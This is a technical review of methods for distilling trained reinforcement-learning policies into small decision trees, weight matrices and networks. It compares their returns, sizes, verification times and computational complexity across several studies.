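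The number of errors a policy makes can be a much worse guide to the reward it loses than this. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the teacher walks left from the middle and, just before the end, steps down to a state worth T points. A policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher at every step but one, but it misses the turn and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, yet reaches a state at the other end worth T − α, where α is less than 1. With T = 30 and α = 0.5, the two policies earn 0 and 29.5 points.

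If errors are weighted by their exact cost, the second policy scores much better, although it gets the teacher's direction wrong. Learning to minimize cost can thus reduce fidelity. The VIPER experiments do not measure this reduction, since they cover returns, tree sizes and checking times but not how often the tree and the network agree.

VIPER's weights are also cruder than the exact loss, since they depend on the worst action in a state and not on the action the tree takes there. This allows the weights to be applied by resampling, without changing the tree-growing program. But if "up" and "stay" both save the ball and only "down" loses it, the weighting penalizes the tree as much for choosing "stay" as for choosing "down". In the corridor, stepping down anywhere except at the turn ends the episode with no reward, so nearly every state has the same weight T and resampling has almost no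 effect. The advantage that Dispoto and colleagues use for weight matrices does distinguish harmless mistakes from disastrous ones.

Some teachers have no Q function because their training produced only action probabilities. For these, VIPER uses the logarithm of each probability in place of Q. If V is the value of the likeliest action, a state in which the network assigns probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gets a weight of about 4.6, and one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets about 0.29. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses a similar quantity, the gap between the network's two highest action scores. Both measure how confident the network is, which may not correspond to how much a mistake would reduce future reward.

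### What the guarantee covers

Bastani and colleagues prove a bound for a version of the method that they call Q-DAgger:

J(π̂) ≤ J(π\*) + Tε + Õ(1)

J is a policy's expected return with the sign reversed. π\* is the teacher, and π̂ is the best policy from any round. ε is the lowest average weighted error that any policy of the chosen kind achieves on the collected states. The last term stays constant as T grows, apart from logarithmic factors. The factor u from DAgger's bound is absent because ε now accounts for how much mistakes reduce the return. If the policy is accurate in the critical states, ε stays small and the gap between J(π̂) and J(π\*) grows at most linearly with T, even in tasks where a single mistake can cause failure.

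The bound does not apply to the trees, as the paper acknowledges. Its proof requires a learner that does almost as well over the rounds as the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Such learners exist when the error is a convex function of the policy's parameters, roughly a bowl with one lowest point. A tree's error jumps whenever a threshold moves past a data point, so it is not convex. VIPER uses CART as a heuristic substitute for such a learner.

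CART is also greedy. At each node it picks the test that best separates the actions, and it never revises earlier choices. This fails when two features matter only in combination. Suppose the correct action is "left" when x and y are both high or both low, and "right" otherwise. Testing x alone leaves an even mixture of actions in both branches, and so does testing y alone. Neither test scores as an improvement, although the two together would determine the action.

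*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) includes a task of this kind. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER's trees with at most three tests per decision scored 0.34, while the best tree of that depth scored 1.00.

A smaller gap between theory and practice is that the theorem requires the number of rounds to grow with T², which is 40,000 for an episode of 200 steps.

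### How large the trees are

Bastani and colleagues count both tests and leaves as nodes. If every test has two branches, a tree of 769 nodes has 384 tests and 385 leaves.

| Task | Nodes | Tests | Tree's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 384 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

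In Atari Pong, plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score, about ten times as many as VIPER. For a return of 20, DAgger needed 3,459 nodes and VIPER needed 127. For a return of 0, which means scoring as often as the opponent, they needed 127 and 31. Bastani and colleagues attribute the difference to VIPER's accuracy in critical states, which is plausible, since the two methods differ mainly in the weights.

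A VIPER tree with 127 nodes loses only one point out of 21, and recovering that point takes another 642 nodes. Someone who wants to understand roughly how to play would do better with the smaller tree, though even that has 63 tests, which is a lot to read through.

The cart-pole tree has a single test, which chooses between two pushes. This is enough for a perfect return on its task, which is to keep a pole upright while moving the cart to the right. It would be hard to tell from looking at the network that such a simple policy is enough.

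*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes VIPER as limited to low-dimensional settings and poorly suited to continuous control. VIPER's half-cheetah result partly answers the second criticism, because the simulated robot's actions are continuous forces and the tree achieved 96% of the network's return. However, the tree contains 4,878 tests, too many to read in practice. Ringer and Tokic's much smaller tree kept only 56% of its teacher's return on this robot, though that teacher was stronger.

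### Proofs about a tree

Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box in feature space, bounded by the thresholds on the path to that leaf. This makes it easy to calculate exactly how far the features can shift before the Pong tree changes its action. A program computes the distance from the current state to every box with a different action and takes the smallest.

Bastani and colleagues did this for five random states, taking just under 2.9 seconds for each. The larger DAgger trees took 36 to 40 seconds. Reluplex, a leading program at the time for proving properties of neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had no answer for the fifth after an hour. It also located the distance only to within 0.1, while the tree method was accurate to 0.00001.

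These times are for two different policies. The researchers ran Reluplex on a separate network that they had trained on the extracted features, because the real teacher takes images as input. The times show that trees are much quicker to check than networks were in 2018, but they don't measure the robustness of the network that won at Pong.

Proving that a controller never loses also requires knowing the rules for how the ball moves. Those rules were unavailable for Atari Pong, so Bastani and colleagues built a toy version in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen keeps a ball bouncing between the walls. Both a network and the 31-node tree extracted from it played this version perfectly for the maximum of 250 steps.

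The proof works by induction. If every ball that starts in the upper half of the screen is back in the upper half within 40 steps, the paddle never misses. The ball's motion and the tree's decisions are both linear within each region, so the claim that some ball fails to return can be written as a long list of linear inequalities. The researchers used a program called Z3 to check whether any values satisfy them all, and the controller is safe if none do.

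Z3 found cases in which the controller could lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The tree had this fault even though it had scored perfectly in play. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix it either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in this situation, or by making the paddle one unit longer. Z3 proved that the controller never loses with either change. Every check took under 5 seconds.

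According to a footnote, the original network did not have this fault, but there was no way of knowing whether it had others. Neither proof attempt is evidence for or against the network, because the first failed on an error made in copying the network and the second succeeded on the repaired tree. The proof is useful if someone will run the tree itself. The counterexample is more useful for learning about the network, since one can start the network from the same position and watch what it does.

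The cart-pole proofs are more limited. The safety proof covers only the first ten steps and assumes a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also tried to prove stability, meaning that the pole settles upright, but found that neither the network nor its tree was stable. A perfect return doesn't require stability, only that the pole stay above a certain height. The researchers then extracted a tree from a classical control algorithm instead of a trained network. This tree had two leaves, each containing a linear rule, and they proved that it was stable close to the upright position. The proof took 3.9 seconds.

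### Searching for the best small tree

VIPER does not guarantee that its trees are the smallest possible or the best of their size. Vos and Verwer tested this by computing the best trees directly. Their method, OMDT, expresses the decision problem as one large optimization. The variables include every test in the tree and the frequency of every action in every state, and the constraints make these frequencies agree with the tree and the environment's transition probabilities. A general-purpose solver then searches for the tree with the highest return. If the search finishes, it proves that no tree of that size has a higher return.

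They compared depth-3 trees, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves, on 13 small problems. VIPER learned from a perfect teacher on each problem. The table gives scores for six of them, on the same scale from 0 for random play to 1 for the best possible policy.

| Problem | States | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 533 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 16 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
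| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 144 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger and antelope | 626 | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Two features in combination | 200 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 2,424 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Across all 13 problems, direct search won eight, tied three and lost two. In seven of them it proved its tree optimal.

Imitation can fail even with a perfect teacher, as in the frozen lake task, where an agent has to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. On the 12 × 12 lake, the teacher often passes through the right-hand part, so VIPER uses some of the tree's eight leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. The tree never gets that far, and it has too few remaining leaves to avoid the holes on the left, where it does go. More computing time would not help, because the tree is already doing what VIPER trains it to do.

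Direct search with OMDT needs a complete table of transition probabilities, which nobody has for Atari Pong, and on a problem with 2,424 states it was still well behind VIPER after two hours. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) breaks the problem into smaller ones, alternating between evaluating the current tree and finding the best tree for those evaluations, and reports solutions an order of magnitude faster. Each tree is the best for the current estimates of future return, but not necessarily the best overall.

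*In Search of Trees*, by Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, describes a method that doesn't need the table. It only requires running the system, which must be deterministic and have a fixed set of starting states. A program searches the trees of a given size, with thresholds taken from a grid. With 40 possible tests and two actions, there are about a million trees of a given shape with three tests and about 4 × 10¹³ with seven, so the program has to skip most of them.

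The program skips a tree when earlier runs show how it would behave. Suppose one tree tests whether the speed is at least 1, and every speed that passed this test during its run was 2.4 or more. Raising the threshold to 2 would produce the same run, so the program moves on to a threshold above 2.4. It also abandons any run that can no longer beat the best one so far.

### Extracting trees or training them

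Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) argue in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* for training trees by ordinary reinforcement learning. Their method, CUSTARD, gives the agent extra actions that check facts about the state, such as whether a feature is above 0.5. The agent chooses each action based only on the results so far. Each check carries a small penalty, and taking a real action erases the results. A neural network can learn this modified task with standard algorithms. Recording which action the trained network chooses after each sequence of results produces a decision tree that matches the network exactly.

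The CUSTARD paper's best argument against VIPER comes from a task called PotholeWorld, in which a car travels 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10% less reward per unit, and the other two contain potholes, each of which subtracts 5 points. An expert avoids the potholes by weaving between lanes two and three, which requires a detailed map of the road. A small tree can't store that map, so it should stay in the first lane for a return of about 45. VIPER's small trees imitate the expert's weaving, but they hit potholes and get a much lower return. CUSTARD's trees choose the first lane when the depth limit is low.

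Without a fixed depth limit, the differences are smaller. VIPER averages 46.3 with trees of depth 6 or 9, depending on the teacher. The three versions of CUSTARD average between 45.4 and 49.2. The lowest score comes from trees with an average depth of about 1, which do little more than stay in the first lane.

Vincze and colleagues draw the more general conclusion that a policy simple enough to read may have to follow an entirely different strategy from the network's, in which case it no longer explains the network. PotholeWorld supports this, since the small tree that imitates the expert drives badly and the best small tree doesn't show how the expert drives.

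A comparison in *DiPRL* (2026) suggests that such gaps also occur in standard tasks. VIPER trees matched their teacher at balancing a pole, but scored 164 against the teacher's 283 on LunarLander and 0.55 against 0.97 on DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door.

The main reply is that trees are hard to train without a teacher, and that copying a good strategy into a tree is much easier once a network has found it. On cart-pole, Bastani and colleagues tried an earlier method that retrains a tree policy as it gathers experience. After 200,000 episodes its return was 104.3, while VIPER reached 200. Vos and Verwer ran a method that trains softened trees by gradient descent and then hardens them, but left it out of their analysis because it did no better than random play. The directly trained linear rules of Vincze and colleagues score 45 on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. The tree that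 Ringer and Tokic extracted scores 355 on a slightly different version of the task, as much as its teacher.

Someone who needs a small controller should search for one directly if the problem is small enough, and should at least compare the result with an extracted tree. Explaining an existing network still requires extraction. If no small tree matches the network, its policy is not simple in terms of the features used, and the explanation may need other features or a larger tree.

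### Pruning, regions and physical features

Three papers from 2026 describe attempts to make extracted policies smaller or easier to read. Ringer and Tokic prune a large tree. Their most successful procedure runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, removes a batch of the least-used nodes and measures the return again. If the return has dropped too far, the procedure splits the batch in half and tests each half separately, continuing until it has isolated the nodes whose removal causes the drop.

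On the version of LunarLander with continuous engine thrust, the full tree of 1,024 leaves had an average return of 236.5. Smaller trees averaged 154.6 with 120 leaves, 206.4 with 32 and 168.2 with 31. The 32-leaf tree keeps about 78% of the teacher's return with about a thirtieth of the full tree's leaves. However, the spread around each average was between 91 and 157 points, so the differences between neighbouring sizes may be mostly noise, and choosing the best size after seeing the results overstates the method's performance.

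Rarely used nodes may be the ones that handle critical states. Measuring the return after each cut protects these nodes only if such states occur during the test runs. The procedure also does not check whether the pruned tree still agrees with the network. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability and acknowledge that only user studies could confirm it.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* uses regions, each with a linear rule, instead of a tree, as Deproost and colleagues did for Mountain Car. It adds regions where the current rule's actions have the lowest value by the teacher's estimates. The table compares this method with adding regions at random, with results averaged over 20 runs.

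| Task | Network's return | Guided return | Guided regions | Random return | Random regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

Using the value estimates reduces the number of regions by 44% to 68%. In the first three tasks this makes little difference to the return. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot, both versions fall far short of the network's return. With 24 features and four motors, 117 regions also take about 14,500 numbers to describe. The guidance might improve if it took into account how much a mistake would reduce the return, as VIPER does. A low value can mean that the robot will do badly whatever action it takes, and then adding a rule there doesn't help.

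One Mountain Car run produced only three regions, described by 15 numbers including the points that define them. On the right-hand slope, the car pushes right with full force. Around the bottom of the valley, the force is −1.846 × position + 39.945 × velocity − 1.567. At position −0.5, this gives a force of 0.16 to the right when the car moves right at 0.02, and full force to the left when it moves left at the same speed. On the left-hand slope, another rule turns the car around. These rules are about as readable as the nine numbers of Kohler and colleagues, and they produce the same behavior at the bottom of the valley.

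*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* focuses on the features instead. Using an "urgency" feature that combines the pole's angle and rate of rotation, its depth-7 tree kept the pole upright for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes, matching its teacher's perfect return. The paper reports that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians but stays within a failure limit of 0.209 radians, which is contradictory. It includes no tree trained without the urgency feature, so the feature's contribution is unknown. A depth-7 tree can have up to 128 leaves, while the cart-pole tree of Bastani and colleagues needed a single decision node for a similar task with only two possible pushes.

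## Size and computing cost measured across about 40,000 distilled policies

The redescriptions so far range from nine numbers for Mountain Car to 4,878 tests for a simulated running robot. Policies of the same form are easy to compare, since a tree with 15 tests is clearly simpler than one with 384. Comparing across forms is harder because it is not obvious whether 15 tests are simpler than 36 weights. Kohler and colleagues fitted about 40,000 small policies to trained networks and compared them using two measures that apply to any form, the time a decision takes and the length of the policy as program text.

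### Effort per decision and total length

Both measures are proxies for simulatability, which Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes for machine-learning models in general. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that simulatability can refer to the calculation needed for one output or to the size of the whole model. Every decision in a weight matrix uses every weight, so a larger matrix needs more calculation per decision, whereas a large tree may need only a few tests per decision. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with a depth of 15 and about 1,800 tests each. A person could follow any single decision in 15 steps or fewer, but would need a very long time to read the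 whole tree.

Lipton concludes that no form of model is inherently readable, and a deep tree or a very wide weight matrix can be less transparent than a compact network.

Kohler and colleagues measured each policy's effort per decision in seconds and its total length in bytes. They chose measures that need no human participants because user studies are expensive and produce results that hold only for particular users, applications and definitions of interpretability.

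### Writing each policy out in full

Measuring policies as software libraries store them would give misleading results. A single command such as "predict" typically runs the policy, whether it is a matrix, a tree or a network. The library may process whole arrays of numbers at once, and the fixed overhead of calling it can outweigh the calculation itself. When Kohler and colleagues measured policies this way, policies of the same class nearly always got similar values, even if one had many times more parameters than another. That contradicts earlier user studies, in which people rated small and large trees differently.

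They therefore "unfold" every policy first, translating it into plain Python code that performs one simple operation after another. A weight matrix becomes one line of arithmetic per action, followed by comparisons to find the highest total, as in the nine-number Mountain Car program. A tree becomes a set of nested if-statements, and a network becomes a long series of sums. In this form, larger policies take longer to run and more bytes to store.

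Unfolding also removes differences between programs, which had distorted earlier comparisons. For example, Kohler and colleagues note that VIPER's verification times came from one program for trees and a very different one for networks.

Size in bytes is still partly arbitrary, because a weight with 16 decimal places takes up more bytes than the same weight with three, which hardly matters to a reader. More importantly, neither bytes nor seconds depend on whether the features mean anything. The Ms. Pac-Man tree of Qian and colleagues tests an unnamed "feature 13", and it would get the same values if that feature were the distance to the nearest ghost. Lipton treats this as a separate property, decomposability, which requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. Seconds and bytes are useful for ranking redescriptions only if their features already meet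 that requirement.

### Teachers, students and tasks

The teachers were existing networks from a public collection, trained with the standard algorithms PPO, DQN and SAC. The students came from 15 policy classes:

| Form | Sizes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight matrix | Set by the numbers of inputs and actions | 1 |
| Decision tree | 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 nodes | 5 |
| Tree with slanted splits | 4, 8, 16, 64 or 128 nodes | 5 |
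| Small network | 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 | 4 |

A slanted split compares a weighted sum of features, instead of a single feature, with a threshold.

Eight of the 16 tasks are classic control problems with 2 to 24 inputs, including Mountain Car and LunarLander. Four are simulated robots with 8 to 17 inputs, and four are Atari games with 20 to 452 inputs. For the games, the students received properties of the objects on the screen instead of pixels. About 35,000 of the policies belong to the control problems, 5,000 to the robots and only 400 to the games, or about seven per class in each game. The conclusions about Atari therefore depend on much less data than those about the other tasks.

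Kohler and colleagues fitted the students by plain cloning, by DAgger and by DAgger with VIPER's weights, using 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. DAgger did better than cloning on the control problems and the robots, and VIPER's weights gave the best results on Atari. The students almost always matched their teachers on the control problems but fell short on average on the robots and the games.

For the main comparison, the researchers took the policy with the highest return from each class, unfolded it and ran it for 100 new episodes on the same processor. They did not report how often each policy agreed with its teacher, so the results describe the computing requirements of small policies that perform well, which may differ from those of small policies that copy a network accurately.

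### The cheapest form depends on the task

On the control problems, trees are quicker to evaluate than networks, but a network can be simpler by size than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Lipton anticipated this difference. Whether trees are more interpretable than networks therefore depends on whether someone wants to follow one decision or read the whole policy.

The type of policy with the best trade-off between return and resource use also varies with the task. It is a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander, whichever measure one uses.

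The likely reason is how each form handles its inputs. Pong has 20 inputs and six actions, so a weight matrix contains 126 numbers and uses all of them at every step. A tree can ignore any input it doesn't need. In LunarLander, good decisions probably depend on smooth combinations of position, speed and angle, which a tree with ordinary splits has to approximate in many small steps. The networks are also tiny. If "2 × 2" means two hidden layers of two neurons each, the smallest LunarLander network has 36 numbers, as many as the weight matrix, and the largest has 484.

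No student solves Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs and 18 actions. Kohler and colleagues take this as support for the view that readable policies are hard to find for tasks with many inputs. But their largest trees had 128 nodes, whereas VIPER needed 769 for a perfect score on Pong, a far simpler game. The result rules out only the small policies they fitted, and a larger tree or better features might still work. (The weight matrix for Seaquest already has 3,258 numbers, so it is hardly readable anyway.)

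To find out which tasks allow small, fast policies, the researchers trained a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) to predict a policy's size and decision time from seven attributes of its task. The number of inputs was the best predictor of both, accounting for 81% of the total importance for decision time and 36% for size. The length of the teacher's episodes came second for decision time, with 11%. For size, the teacher's score and its margin over the score that counts as solving the task each accounted for 17%. Since there were only 16 tasks, each with a single value for every attribute, these percentages could change considerably if a few tasks were added or removed.

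On Pong, only policies that were simple enough solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity acts as regularization, which stops a policy from fitting accidental details of its training data. Poor training could also explain the Pong result, because the more complex policies included networks trained with default settings for 500 iterations.

They also checked their measures against the time needed to prove properties of a policy. For each task they generated 500 random questions of the form "is there any state in this range where the policy chooses an action in that range?" and kept the times for those whose answer was no. The times rose steeply with both measures. The test covered only networks, because checking trees would have required different software, so it supports the ranking of networks against each other but not against trees.

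### How well the measures predict human performance

No people took part in this study. Kohler and colleagues compare their results with published user studies, which found trees easier to understand than models based on equations.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) ran a more direct test in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They rewrote classifiers in pure Python and counted the operations for each input, as one could do with an unfolded policy. They then asked 1,000 people to work out the output of a tree, a logistic regression and a small network by hand, and afterwards to predict the output for a slightly different input. They analysed the 930 participants who passed an attention check and reported making a full effort.

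| Correct answers | Tree | Logistic regression | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in each of the first two rows, so people could barely predict how a change would affect the network, even though it had only three hidden neurons.

People took longer when a model needed more operations, which supports using decision time as a stand-in for human effort. Trees were the only models whose accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than about 100 operations, though only the networks in their study were that large. A LunarLander weight matrix needs at least 67 operations (32 multiplications, 32 additions and three comparisons), which is not far from that number.

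The comparison was slightly unfair to logistic regression. Participants had to convert the weighted sum into a probability and compare it with 0.5, even though checking whether the sum was positive would have given the same answer. A weight matrix for choosing actions doesn't need the conversion to a probability. The study also tested only individual decisions, so it provides no evidence on whether size in bytes predicts how well people understand a whole policy.

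Language models could replace the participants at lower cost. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a model can make correct predictions without using the explanation it is given. Those predictions would then be weak evidence that the explanation helps anyone.

### Why neither form is always smaller

The mixed results for Pong and LunarLander reflect a general difference between trees and weight matrices. Some simple rules need only a few weights but a huge tree, and a tiny tree can express some rules that no weight matrix can express.

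Suppose a policy sounds an alarm if more than half of n sensors report a fault, where n is odd. As a weighted sum, this takes n weights of 1 and a threshold of (n + 1)/2. With 21 sensors, the policy adds up the faults and sounds the alarm if there are at least 11.

In any tree that makes the same decisions by testing one sensor at a time, the path to a leaf that sounds the alarm must include at least (n + 1)/2 tests that found faults. If it included fewer, the untested sensors could all be working, so the faults would be in the minority and the alarm would be wrong. By the same argument, the path to a leaf that gives no alarm must include at least (n + 1)/2 tests that found working sensors. Every path therefore has at least (n + 1)/2 different tests, and since each test splits a path in two, the tree has at least 2^((n+1)/2) leaves. For n = 21, that is 2¹¹, or 2,048.

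The real number is much higher. If exactly 11 of the 21 sensors are faulty, the path has to test all 11 before the alarm can sound. Different sets of 11 faulty sensors therefore end at different leaves, and there are 352,716 such sets. The same count applies to the leaves where the alarm stays silent, so the tree needs 705,432 leaves. A tree that stops as soon as either side has 11 votes has exactly that many. This fits a general bound cited in *On the Trade-off between the Number of Nodes and the Number of Trees* (Akutsu, Melkman and Takasu, 2023) that a single tree for a majority vote over n inputs needs on the order of 2ⁿ/√n nodes. If several trees may vote, 21 trees with one test each are enough.

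The tree is huge, but it reaches a decision after only 11 to 21 tests. The weighted sum always takes 21 additions, so the two policies would look about equally simple if decision time were the only measure.

An approximate tree can be smaller but loses a lot of fidelity. A tree that takes a vote among only 11 of the sensors has 924 leaves and agrees with the full vote on about 77% of all possible inputs.

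For the opposite case, suppose a policy acts if exactly one of two switches is on. A tree tests the first switch and then the second, and has four leaves. A weighted sum w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + b can't express this rule if the policy acts when the total is positive. Either switch alone must trigger the action, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. But the policy must not act when both switches are off or both are on, so b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. With an extra column for the product of the two switches, the weighted sum can express the rule, since f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ is 1 when exactly one is on and 0 otherwise.

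A large tree is thus weak evidence that a network's policy is complicated. The policy may be a simple vote, so it makes sense to try a weight matrix, or a feature that counts the votes, before concluding that it is complicated.

### The cost of fitting

Fitting a weight matrix takes little computation. Logistic regression has no misleading local optima, so standard software can reliably find the best weights. With 100,000 recorded states, eight features and four actions, one pass through the data takes about 3.2 million multiplications.

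Growing a tree greedily also takes little computation. For each new test, the program sorts the states by each feature and tries the possible thresholds, which takes roughly 13 million comparisons per level of the tree for the same data. But the tree may be much larger than necessary. Ringer and Tokic observed that a CartPole tree keeps growing far beyond what the task requires if the program allows it. They later pruned one such policy to six leaves without loss of performance. Some of the extra tests have no effect because both branches lead to the same action, and merging those branches doesn't change any decision.

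Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, prove that for some rules that fit into a small tree, CART and similar greedy programs build an exponentially larger one if they have to match the rule exactly. This can happen even with the two switches if they are hidden among many irrelevant features. Since neither switch looks useful by itself, a program that picks tests by correlation can grow on the order of 2ⁿ leaves before it does better than chance, although four would be enough.

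Blanc and colleagues also analyse a better criterion for this case, a feature's influence, which is the probability that flipping the feature changes the action. Both switches have the highest possible influence, so the program finds them immediately. Estimating influence requires the teacher's actions in altered situations, and a trained network can supply these for any number of situations.

Nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the smallest tree, and probably none exists. Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, study a problem almost identical to redescription. A program can get a trained model's output on any input, and some small tree is guaranteed to match the model. The program must find a tree of nearly that size that agrees with the model on almost all inputs. They prove that this is NP-hard, even if the tree may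 be twice or even a hundred times as large as the smallest one, so an efficient method would also solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe have no efficient solution.

The best known exact method takes time that grows exponentially with the number of features, n. For yes-or-no features, 2ⁿ is about a million when n is 20 and about 10⁵⁴ when n is 180. A faster method from 1989 can produce larger trees, and Koch and colleagues note that nobody has since found a way to make its trees smaller.

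The difficulty remains when starting from an existing tree. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) describes earlier proofs that shrinking a given tree to the smallest equivalent one is NP-hard, and that even getting within a certain constant factor of the smallest size is hard. Pruning can therefore produce a small tree, but usually with no guarantee that a much smaller one doesn't exist.

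These are worst-case results. Vos and Verwer's solver proved its trees optimal on seven of 13 small problems, so the search can succeed when there are few states and the tree is shallow.

### The cost of answering questions

People usually want to use a redescription to answer questions, such as what would have to change for the policy to choose differently. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard such questions are for trees, single weighted sums and neural networks, in the simple case of yes-or-no features and two possible outputs. In the table, "easy" means that some method answers the question in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy. "Hard" means that researchers believe no such method exists.

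| Question | Tree | Weighted sum | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few features must change to change the action? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Do these feature values guarantee the action? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| In how many of the possible situations does the policy choose it? | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Networks do worst overall, as is commonly believed. One question is hard to answer for trees but easy for weighted sums, and for another the reverse is true.

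To find the smallest set of features that guarantees the action chosen by a weighted sum, one ranks the features by how strongly they favour that action and adds them from the top until the rest could no longer reverse the decision. In a tree, the path to the leaf always guarantees the action but may include unnecessary tests. For example, if a tree takes a majority vote of three sensors and finds a fault, then no fault, then a fault, the path contains all three results, although the first and third alone settle the vote. Finding the smallest set for a tree means comparing all the leaves, and Barceló and colleagues prove that this is NP-complete.

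Counting the inputs that lead to a given action is easier for a tree than for a weighted sum. With n binary features, a leaf reached after t different tests covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, so for a tree one adds up these numbers over all leaves with that action. For a weighted sum, one has to count the combinations of weights that exceed a threshold, which is as hard as counting all the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding its limit. In practice, the count is manageable if the weights are small whole numbers, and efficient methods can approximate it for any weights, but neither remedy works for networks.

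Even when counting is easy, the time it takes depends on the size of the policy. Counting is easy for the tree that takes a vote among 21 sensors, for example, but the program still has to go through 705,432 leaves.

Kohler and colleagues cite this paper by Barceló and colleagues for the claim that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. The paper proves something weaker, that the questions it studies belong to classes of problems that most researchers consider intractable in the worst case, and it reports no timings. Its one result about network depth is that, under a standard type of assumption, the question about the smallest change is harder for certain networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. Barceló and colleagues state that their measure is not the definitive notion of interpretability, since most definitions depend on people.

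### Small policies that outscore their teacher

A smaller policy doesn't always get a lower reward. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) gives an example. The controller's task is to keep a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 lines running for up to three weeks. When a line is close to overload, the controller can reroute power by moving equipment between busbars, the conductors in a substation that connect several lines, generators or loads. It chooses from 219 possible actions, and its inputs include the load on each line and how the equipment is currently connected.

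The teacher is a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. To train the students, the researchers recorded only situations in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit. For each situation, they sampled three actions from the network's probabilities. They then fitted a tree with at most 100 leaves and a forest of 100 larger trees, and tested everything on 100 new episodes.

| Controller | Size | Agreement with network | Mean reward | Full three weeks |
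|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | – | – | 1,821 | 3 |
| Network | over 121,000 weights | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Single tree | 199 nodes | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 190,628 nodes | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

Agreement here means that the tree chose the action to which the network gave the highest probability. In 99.9% of the test situations, the tree's choice was among the network's three most probable actions.

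Dmitruka and Freivalds offer several explanations for the students' success. The network had not finished learning, and its choices were still partly random. At the end of training, they were on average about as uncertain as an even choice among four actions. The students always take the same action in the same situation. They also learned only from stressful situations, where decisions matter most. Trees are also well suited to inputs such as "is this element connected to busbar 1?", which may contain a simpler signal than the continuous line loads.

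The results don't distinguish between these explanations. One could test them by having the network take its most likely action at every step. If it then performed as well as the tree, removing randomness would explain the whole gain.

Another useful comparison would be a controller that always takes the same action. The network used 149 different actions in the recorded data, but one of them, which reconfigures substation 8, was by far the most common. In the drawing of the top of the tree, a single leaf with this action covers 89.6% of the samples. If that share also holds in the test situations, always choosing this action would agree with the network at least 67.9% of the time (78.3% minus the other 10.4%), which would make the tree's 78.3% much less impressive. The tree and the forest also survived for almost the same number of steps (472,802 and 472,804), although their agreement with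 the network differs by 15 percentage points. Perhaps most of the gain comes from a few switching actions that both perform.

The reported times provide little evidence about how much computing the policies need. The network took 3.1 milliseconds per step and the tree 3.0, but a policy that does nothing took 3.8. Most of that time must come from the simulator, a distortion that unfolding the policies and timing them separately would avoid.

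A more basic problem is that the tree would lead a reader to think the policy responds to how the grid is connected, when the network appears to respond mostly to how heavily the lines are loaded. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much each controller depends on its inputs by shuffling the values of one input at a time. The network depended mainly on line loads, above all the load on line 11, while the tree depended mainly on the connections, above all the busbar of one element. Shuffling is an unreliable test when inputs are correlated, and the connections do affect the loads.

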